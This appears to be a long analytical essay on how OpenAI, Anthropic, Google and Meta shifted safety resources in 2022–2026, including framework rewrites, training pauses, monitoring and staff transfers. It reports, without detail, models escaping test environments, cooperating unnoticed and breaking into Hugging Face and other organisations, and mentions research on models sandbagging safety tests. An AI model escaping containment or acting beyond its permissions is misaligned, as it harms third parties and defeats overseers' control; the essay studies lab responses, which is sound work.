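Sam Altman ran OpenAI and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic throughout 2026, yet both companies made large changes to their safety work that year. Their record serves as what economists call a placebo test, which repeats a before-and-after comparison where the supposed cause was absent. If safety resources shift as much under the same chief executive as under a new one, then something other than a change of leader can produce shifts of that size.

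### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outgrew its safety controls. Firstpost reported that the third version, published in February 2026, removed that requirement.

Anthropic now promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks, according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon and the safeguards weren't ready, the old rules would have required Anthropic to stop, but under the new ones it could continue if a rival was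 close behind.

The policy's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation. The argument is reasonable if a less careful rival would soon build the same model anyway. But a lab is most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so the exception applies when the promise would have mattered most.

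In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to make the change, but he thought its experiment in restraining itself was over. He expected the company to do whatever it thought right at the time, leaving outsiders to decide how far to trust its judgement. He didn't conclude that it had stopped caring about safety.

The rewrite gave Anthropic's executives more authority but did not change staff or compute. A test result could previously oblige them to stop, but after the rewrite they could weigh it against a rival's progress. Amodei was chief executive under both versions, so competition explains the change better than leadership does.

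### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's response

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI did not seem to know that the agents had been working together. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

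OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described this as the first time the company had paused development over safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the pause applied to reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

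The new procedures also gave safety staff more authority, at least on paper. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or evaluation. This puts the burden of proof on continuing the run, whereas the Superalignment team had to persuade executives when it wanted more compute.

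OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September and held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

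Forlini reported that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before the incident. By November it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that used tools. It had also decided to train these models without live internet access. The November document is vaguer about who makes the final decisions. It says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, but not when either must do so.

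OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident is the obvious explanation for all this. Before the attack, OpenAI's framework already committed it to pausing development at the "critical" level of cyber risk. Astra might have reached that level, so the rule may partly explain the pause.

Employees had also put pressure on the company. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result.

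Altman's views would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI did. In an April 2026 profile in The New Yorker, he said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Four months later, with Altman still chief executive, OpenAI had stopped some of its most important training. The August announcement also came within weeks of the disputed break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, so the company may have been increasing resources for some safety work while reducing them for other safety work.

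### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI said that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute needed for some work. This figure is relative to the model use that OpenAI monitors, and it varies a lot with the type of work. It is easily confused with the 20% of compute that OpenAI promised for superalignment in 2023. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* has a headline about companies devoting 20% of their resources to the problem, although the article explains that this is wrong.

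Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 30 of them to run models under monitoring. If the monitors need another 6 units, they use 20% as much compute as the models they monitor, but 6% of the company's total. Monitoring only 10 units of work would take 2 units.

In September, OpenAI's Mark Chen gave a different figure, telling MIT Technology Review that 5–10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety work. This figure is more useful for studying safety allocation because it describes a transfer from one purpose to another. But the size of the transfer also depends on what the percentage is measured against. If OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to train new models, 5–10% of the total is 5 to 10 units, while 5–10% of the training compute is 2 to 4.

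A transfer of 5–10% also doesn't show safety's new share of compute, because OpenAI has not published the old share. A gain of 5 units would more than triple safety's compute if it started with 2 units, but increase it by only half if it started with 10. Adding Mark Chen's figure to the compute used for monitoring could count some compute twice, since some of what moved may be running the monitors.

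On the more generous reading, the transfer is large even compared with the 2023 pledge. If OpenAI's compute has grown at least fourfold since then, 5% of today's total is at least as much as 20% of the 2023 total. Altman was chief executive both when the Superalignment team's requests failed and when this transfer happened.

### Anthropic moves staff to safety

On 19 August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents it announced in July. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic meant it saw no need for a broader pause, but the public learned about the narrower pauses only when the company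 chose to reveal them.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That total overstates the growth in safety work as most researchers would define it. Some of the engineers may have worked on stopping models from breaking out of tests, but reliability work can include keeping a service running under heavy demand, and privacy work often protects customers' data. Anthropic also reassigned some researchers from pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model.

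In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he now thought companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He said that Anthropic had always put substantial effort into studying and reducing AI risks, but that over the previous few months he had become convinced this was not enough, because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer.

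Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* explains that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, though some headlines described this as a pause in releases. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

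In the months before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic had moved "dozens" of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. At the time of the announcement, it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The dozens may include the pretraining researchers reassigned by August, so adding up every announcement could count them twice.

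If "dozens" means at least 24, the two groups come to more than 124 people, which exceeds Glass.ai's estimate of Anthropic's entire full-time safety staff, 119. Even if Anthropic had twice that many safety staff, the transfers would have increased their number by about half within months. By comparison, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team added between 14 and 24 people in the 20 months that included its merger with Brain. The teams have different remits, so the companies can't be fairly compared on these figures, but the transfers show that a lab can make a very large transfer of staff to safety without a new chief executive.

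Even a leader who cared little about catastrophe would have commercial reasons to do some of the new work. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and wanted to protect its research secrets in the same way. The security that keeps a hostile government from stealing a dangerous model also protects valuable models from competitors. Mathur reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is a poor measure of staff effort, because AI tools now find such flaws very quickly.

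Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that the company had found a way to use AI against encryption, but Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown. The company also faced pressure from protesters, more than 100 of whom had gathered outside its offices on the day of its stock-market debut, and from a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

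The delay also seems to contradict the reason Anthropic gave in February, that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe. But Anthropic was not quite alone in November, because OpenAI had been holding back its own models. If Anthropic also thought it had a significant lead, the delay was consistent with its new policy. Competition could then help explain both decisions. When the race was close, keeping the promise to pause seemed likely to put Anthropic too far behind, but it could wait six weeks once its rivals were moving more slowly.

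### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that 100 people changed jobs. A rival could detect the delay only from the next model's release date, and a model could be late for other reasons. The companies' programmes for outside assessors could help, but most of these assessments examine models rather than how companies divide their resources.

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The agreements it signed with four organisations in November were much narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the four organisations could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

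The terms differ between the organisations, according to Mowshowitz. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce has only six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour more broadly than in a single training run.

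Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They therefore won't verify Mark Chen's compute figure. Apollo may find out how well OpenAI's monitoring works, which is arguably more useful to know than its cost, but that would not show whether the company had taken chips away from training. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 to study how test results affect release decisions. Such a study would provide better evidence of authority than anything in the current agreements.

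OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The restrictions have a legitimate purpose, which is to protect trade secrets. But Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. Mowshowitz also thinks neither lab has fully kept the promise.

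Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators as well. NPR mentions a November report by METR on how much Anthropic uses AI to develop new models faster. The report alarmed some people in the field, so outside access can produce findings awkward for the company. If METR could also compare staff lists from August 2026 and August 2027, it could check whether the people Anthropic had moved were still doing safety work.

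### How long the changes lasted

Most of the pauses were short, while the changes to monitoring lasted longer.

| Change | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in training | Over after two weeks |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Still in place and covering more work |
| OpenAI's transfer of 5–10% of compute | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier reinforcement learning | Mostly over by 1 September |
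| Anthropic's August staff transfers | Set to end when teams met certain criteria |
| Anthropic's transfer of dozens of technical staff | "Indefinite" |
| Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 others | Under way |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Due to last until January, or longer |

"Indefinite" means that Anthropic had set no end date, not that the move was permanent. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the November measures as experiments rather than lasting commitments. One measure required Anthropic to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one, while he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law. If the engineers return to their old teams in spring 2027, a study comparing November 2025 with November 2027 might find no change.

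How long a change lasts matters when comparing the effects of incidents with those of new leaders. A two-week pause shows that an incident can interrupt a company's plans, but Google DeepMind's safety team grew for at least 20 months. A six-week delay is therefore weak evidence that incidents can produce the same kind of change. Anthropic's transfers would be much stronger evidence if most of the transferred staff were still in their new jobs a year later.

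### Similar incidents, different responses

These cases show that incidents and competition can move safety resources without a change of chief executive. They don't show that chief executives are interchangeable, because another person might have responded differently to the same events. For example, an attack might lead one chief executive to move 8% of compute to safety when another would have moved 2%. A researcher who sees only the first company can tell that the attack was enough to start a transfer, but not that 6 percentage points of it depended on who was in charge.

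The summer of 2026 allows a rough comparison of how labs reacted to attacks by their models. Besides the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, KTVU lists one by a Meta model, which Meta announced on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed the Gemini attacks only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack within about a week of its end and then paused training. The companies' leaders might explain the difference, but the Hugging Face attack was also much harder to hide because the victim had already detected it.

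Anthropic's November delay is the hardest of these changes to explain without considering the company's chief executive. If Amodei was right that no incident prompted the delay, he chose to postpone an expensive project less than two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public. The shares rose about 7% after the announcement, but he could not have counted on that. Another chief executive with the same staff, chips and competitors might well have started training in November.

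## Commercial shocks that arrived with the leadership changes

A commercial shock is a sudden change in competition, funding or costs, such as a rival's launch or a round of layoffs. Most of the leadership changes at Google, OpenAI and Meta came within a few months of one, so the shock may have caused a safety change that looks like the new leader's work.

The table gives the number of days from each shock to a leadership change and to a safety change at the same company. A minus sign means the leadership change came before the shock.

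| Shock | Leadership change | Safety change | Days to leadership change | Days to safety change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT, 30 Nov 2022 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind, 20 Apr 2023 | Google lays off at least three responsible-AI staff, Jan 2023 | 141 | 51 |
| Alphabet announces 12,000 layoffs, 20 Jan 2023 | Same merger | Same layoffs | 90 | 0 |
| Microsoft announces 10,000 layoffs, 18 Jan 2023 | Suleyman joins, 19 Mar 2024 | Ethics and Society team ends, 6 Mar 2023 | 426 | 47 |
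| Microsoft launches Bing's chatbot, 7 Feb 2023 | Same arrival | Same closure | 406 | 27 |
| OpenAI staff prepare to sell shares, late 2023 | Board dismisses Altman, 17 Nov 2023 | Superalignment team ends, May 2024 | Sale under way | About 180 from the dismissal |
| OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, 2 Oct 2024 | Murati and two others announce exits, 25 Sep 2024 | AGI Readiness team closes, 23 Oct 2024 | −7 | 21 |
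| OpenAI completes its restructuring, 28 Oct 2025 | None at the top | Mission Alignment team closes, Feb 2026 | – | 96–123 |
| OpenAI announces a draft listing, 8 Jun 2026 | Simo steps down, Jul 2026 | Safety teams move under research, reported 10 Jul 2026 | About 32 | 32 |
| Meta releases Llama 4, 5 Apr 2025 | Wang becomes chief AI officer, 30 Jun 2025 | Meta revises its safety framework, 8 Apr 2026 | 86 | 368 |
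| Meta agrees the $14.3 billion Scale AI deal, mid-Jun 2025 | Same appointment | Same revision | About 17 | About 300 |

Some of these dates are approximate. Investors negotiate for weeks before a funding round closes, so OpenAI was already well into negotiations when Murati and her colleagues left, a week before the money arrived. The 2023 share sale, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, took months to arrange and has no single date.

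A short gap between events can also mislead. Microsoft's layoffs came 47 days before it closed its ethics team, but they can explain at most the last seven job losses, because the team had already lost the rest in the October 2022 reorganisation. Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, announced on 23 January 2023 and put at $10 billion in press reports, also came too late to explain the October cut, as did Bing's chatbot.

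### One shock causes both changes

ChatGPT gave Google's leaders a reason to merge their AI groups and to give safety reviewers less say. Three weeks after the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times story that Google saw tools like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* described managers moving teams onto new AI products. When Google merged the groups in April, Alba and Love called it the company's latest move to avoid falling behind.

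The reviewers lost influence months before the merger. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes a December 2022 meeting where Jen Gennai told her Responsible Innovation team that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on readiness for release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but she said 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

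In March 2023 Gennai overruled members of her team who had concluded that the Bard chatbot was not ready because it could cause harm, according to people familiar with the matter. Google released Bard soon afterwards. Gennai said the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm.

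Demis Hassabis took over Brain only on 20 April, after reviewers had already lost authority. A researcher who compared early 2022 with early 2024 would probably find that loss and might wrongly blame the merger for it.

Adjusting for a commercial shock avoids attributing its effect to a new leader. For example, a rival's launch might lower the share of resources going to safety by 2 percentage points at two labs, only one of which replaces its leader. If the new leader doesn't change the share further, subtracting the other lab's change gives the leader's true effect, which is zero.

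The adjustment also depends on how much authority reviewers had to begin with. Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the Inquirer that people who warned of harms had never had power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting." In her view, Google had been slow to release its AI because the potential gain didn't justify the risk to its reputation, and ChatGPT changed that. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary. If they and Gebru are right, reviewers had less authority to lose than Google's earlier caution suggests.

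Google's layoffs were a separate shock. Love, Alba and Bergen (2023) reported that Alphabet cut more than 6% of its workforce after investors pressed it to curb spending. Reuters' *Alphabet cuts 12,000 jobs after pandemic hiring spree, refocuses on AI* (2023) noted that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had also laid off thousands of people in a weak economy. Alphabet might therefore have made much the same cuts if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

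The responsible-AI team lost at least three people in these layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. At the company-wide rate of 6%, a team of 50 would have lost three. The responsible-AI team lost a larger share of its staff than Google as a whole if it had fewer than 50 people, and may have lost a smaller share if it had many more. Google had not said how large the team was.

### The shock acts through a new leader

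A commercial failure at Meta seems to have changed safety work partly by changing who was in charge. Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025, and in June Mark Zuckerberg agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) quoted an analyst who said the Llama models had "seemingly stalled" while rivals improved theirs. Wang told staff his reorganisation would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity".

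Summer Yue followed Wang from Scale to Meta to work on safety, and the revised framework later made the chief AI officer responsible for the risk team's resources. If Wang was behind these changes, he did affect safety, even though Meta might never have hired him if Llama 4 had succeeded.

A careless adjustment for the failure would remove part of the new leader's effect. Suppose several labs release disappointing models, and half of them appoint a new leader in response. The disappointment raises a lab's safety share by 0.5 points, because the lab starts to test its models more carefully, and a new leader raises it by another 1.5. Lab A has both, so its share rises by 2 points. The average rise among these labs is 0.5 plus half of 1.5, or 1.25 points. A researcher who subtracts that average from Lab A's rise to remove the effect of the shock is left with 0.75 points, half of the new leader's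 actual effect.

The error comes from subtracting changes that other new leaders made. Using only the labs that kept their leaders gives the correct result, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. For Meta, a comparison lab that kept its leaders is hard to find. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in the summer of 2026, but Google also changed its AI leadership.

The Scale deal is even harder to adjust for because it was also how Meta hired Wang. No other lab made the same investment without such an appointment, so there is no comparison case.

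Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, mostly for data centres and their equipment. This was more Zuckerberg's response to competition than an outside shock. Meta could afford it because its revenue, nearly all from advertising, had reached $46.6 billion in one quarter. Safety's share of capital spending would have fallen unless spending on safety teams' equipment also grew by about 85%.

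### The leader brings on the shock

A company's leaders decide when to seek money and how much, so funding rounds and stock-market listings are not purely external shocks. The day after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving, Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* that Altman was prepared to burn billions of dollars a year in pursuit of AGI but needed to keep securing funds. Hetzner thought this required constantly delivering results ahead of rivals such as Google.

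That October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could reportedly turn their money into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. OpenAI finished the restructuring in October 2025, turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its nonprofit parent kept a stake of about 26%.

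Altman's plans required far more money after that. The Paypers reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in late March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and that it expected to spend about $122 billion on computing power for AI research alone by 2028. If investors expect rapid growth, and that growth leaves less for safety, Altman bears some responsibility because he chose a strategy that needed their money.

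Adjusting for funding that a new leader raised would hide her responsibility for its effects. Suppose a new chief executive's own priorities lower a lab's safety share by 0.5 points. She also raises money that comes with growth targets, and meeting them lowers the share by another 1.5 points. Comparing her lab with one that has the same targets but kept its old leader would give an effect of −0.5 points. But the lab would have avoided the entire 2-point fall by appointing someone who didn't seek the money. A board choosing between candidates should care about the 2 points, because the smaller figure measures only how she treats safety once the targets are in place.

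Altman led OpenAI before and after each of these rounds, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate his effect. The 2026 listing decisions are more useful, because two chief executives faced a similar choice. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed draft IPO papers, and *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (Axios, 2026) described a race with Anthropic, which had also filed. In September, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing because of what safety and alignment would require. Amodei called for slower AI development the same day, but Anthropic went ahead with its listing and raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

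Altman's stated reason probably doesn't fully explain the delay. According to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026), The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027. OpenAI had also said in its *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that a listing "may be a while" because some things would be easier as a private company. Despite the delay, OpenAI still needed investors, and by October it was rushing to raise private money at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion before Anthropic's debut, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings* (2026).

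The different choices still show that a listing is partly a leader's decision. This makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's safety merger of July 2026 to its preparations to go public. The merger became known 32 days after the company announced its filing, and Axios described that summer's executive exits as part of a retooling before the expected listing. If Altman approved both the filing and the retooling, a researcher who subtracts the effect of the listing also subtracts the effect of some of his decisions.

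It is also unclear whether a listing increases or reduces the resources for safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Anthropic had about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, which gives it a strong reason to keep sales growing. But the money it raised could pay for a lot of safety research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Eleven days later, he delayed the next model, which fits the promise, though public shareholders had hardly had time to apply any pressure.

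### How far rivals can serve as comparisons

ChatGPT affected every large AI company at once, but it threatened some much more than others, so rivals that kept their leaders are imperfect comparisons for Google.

Google earned much of its money from search, and according to the Inquirer, a chatbot's single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Meta's advertising ran on social networks, which chatbots threatened less directly, but its AI staff still felt the pressure. Three months before ChatGPT came out, Meta had released its own chatbot, Blenderbot, which Yann LeCun said was boring "because it was made safe". Employees then circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

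When ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had no public chatbot and no older business to protect. The excitement about ChatGPT probably helped Anthropic, since it gave investors a reason to fund OpenAI's competitors.

The usual difference-in-differences calculation removes a shock only if it would have changed both labs' safety shares by the same amount. Let λ stand for a lab's exposure to the shock and Δφ for what the shock does to a lab with an exposure of 1. The calculation then gives

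estimate = true effect of the leader + (λ of affected lab − λ of comparison lab) × Δφ

In a hypothetical example, ChatGPT lowers the safety share by 2 percentage points at a lab as exposed as Google, and Google's new leader raises it by 0.5 points. Google's safety share therefore falls by a net 1.5 points.

| Comparison lab | Exposure | Change in its safety share | Estimated effect of Google's leader |
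|---|---|---|---|
| Equally exposed lab | 1 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Meta | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Anthropic | −0.25 | +0.5 | −2 |

Only a comparison with a lab equally exposed to the commercial shock would correctly show the leader's effect on safety, and no such lab existed. Comparing with Meta or Anthropic makes a leader who helped safety appear to have harmed it.

These comparisons could still be useful if the direction of the error is known. If ChatGPT lowered safety shares, and lowered Google's the most, comparisons with less exposed rivals make Hassabis, Google's new leader, look worse than he was. If Google's share still rose faster than Meta's, that would be fairly good evidence that something other than ChatGPT had helped, possibly Hassabis. But competition can also increase safety work, for instance when a lab copies a rival's safety team, and then the same comparisons would make him look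 better than he was.

Microsoft's case shows how hard it is to rank companies by their exposure to ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was selling access to ChatGPT's technology, so the launch was more of an opportunity than a threat. Yet it closed its ethics team ten months before Google broke up Responsible Innovation. The chance to overtake a rival can evidently create as much pressure to launch quickly as the fear of falling behind.

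Microsoft and Meta are better comparisons than Anthropic for Google's layoffs in early 2023. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut thousands of jobs, while Anthropic was a young company that was still growing.

*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that OpenAI had raised an alarm, much like the one Pichai raised at Google three years earlier. Google had put a new leader in charge of Brain within five months of ChatGPT's launch, whereas Altman stayed in his job. About two months after its alarm, OpenAI closed its seven-person Mission Alignment team. It had also completed its restructuring in October 2025, so even without a new chief executive, two commercial events might explain the closure.

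## Which safety commitments outlasted the leaders who made them

Commercial pressure and new leaders can both weaken a safety commitment. A chief executive can quietly abandon a promise made in an interview much more easily than a legal requirement, which only a legislature can repeal.

### Who can end a commitment

A lab can be bound to safety work in at least seven ways.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Who can end it | Would outsiders notice? |
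|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Google's plan to double its AI ethics team | The chief executive | Only if the promise includes a number and a date, and the company reports results |
| Budget line | OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets | Whoever sets the next budget | Rarely, unless someone leaks it |
| Named team | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | The executive above it | Usually, though often weeks later |
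| Written framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive, unless the board objects | Yes, if they compare the versions |
| Board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | If it closes, but not if it stops objecting |
| Contract | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research | The two parties, or it can expire | The other party would |
| Law | California's SB 53 | The state legislature | Yes |

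Some of these commitments depend on others. Google's Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the company's AI Principles. When Google broke up that team in January 2024, the principles could have lost much of their practical effect even if their wording stayed the same.

A contract binds a new chief executive as much as the old one, and the other party knows the terms. If OpenAI withdrew Apollo's access halfway through its work, Apollo's staff would notice at once. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes Apollo and the other three organisations as "pilot" assessors, and some of their agreements last only weeks or months. A new leader who disliked outside scrutiny could let the agreements expire.

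### How OpenAI rewrote its framework

The Preparedness Framework is the best commitment to trace through several changes of leader, because OpenAI published two versions of it. Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Dylan Scandinaro have each led the Preparedness team. Sam Altman was chief executive during each of their tenures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came out on 18 December 2023, a month after the board crisis. It covered the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act on their own. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical before and after adding safeguards, and could release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

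OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, about three weeks after Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing it.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Risk must be medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
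| Further development | Risk must be high or lower after safeguards | Halt at the critical level until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Regular reports | Monthly, from the Preparedness team | One for each model the framework covers |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Safety drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | "Deprioritized" |
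| Choice of safety advisers | By OpenAI's leaders, in consultation with the board | By OpenAI's leaders |
| Exception if a rival releases a dangerous model | None | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Final decision | Chief executive, but the board can reverse it | The same |

The loss of the "medium" limit, which Fortune (2025) highlighted, is a smaller change than it sounds, because the old rule also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities once safeguards had brought the risk down. The main difference is in how OpenAI decides that the safeguards are good enough. It used to rerun the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. There is good reason to look for a better one, because some safeguards, such as banning suspicious users, can protect the public without changing a model's score on any test.

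OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new requirements as stronger. But "sufficiently minimize" requires more judgement than a fixed level, so the rule depends more on who applies it.

Before OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's release, it must confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. This exception is narrower than Fortune's report that OpenAI might release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Ten months later, Anthropic also cited competitors' behaviour when it dropped its promise to pause.

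The list of key changes that OpenAI attached to the new version mentions the safety drills and the exception for rivals. It doesn't mention the end of the monthly reports, or that OpenAI's leaders no longer have to consult the board when they choose the Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that recommends whether a model is safe to release.

The list also leaves out a change to how OpenAI tests models. In 2023 it promised to test models it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse, such as designing a biological weapon. Such tests show what a determined attacker might get out of a model. The 2025 version calls for testing a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and mentions fine-tuning only for certain cases, such as when OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused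 the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

The new version was stricter in other ways. It added research on models that deliberately do badly in safety tests or undermine the safeguards on them. It let employees ask for a summary of test results. It also made the chief executive, or someone he chose, responsible for "resourcing" the framework, but it set no minimum for staff or compute. Several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the document voluntarily, according to Fortune.

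For a study of leadership, the most important change may be that the framework's section on who makes decisions no longer mentions the Preparedness team. The 2023 version listed the team's duties there, but the 2025 version lists only those of the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders and the board. When the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, the framework had been able to operate without it for over a year, at least on paper.

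Under both versions of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group gave advice and the chief executive made the decision. A named team did much of the testing but did not make the decision, although The Next Web wrote that it had "owned that call" when a model reached a critical threshold. The head of Preparedness could warn people about a model but could not stop it, which probably helped the framework survive three changes of head.

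### The first model at the critical level

OpenAI's models approached the framework's "high" level for biology in June 2025, when several teams shared the Preparedness work. OpenAI says it responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. Astra was a harder test because the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a "critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

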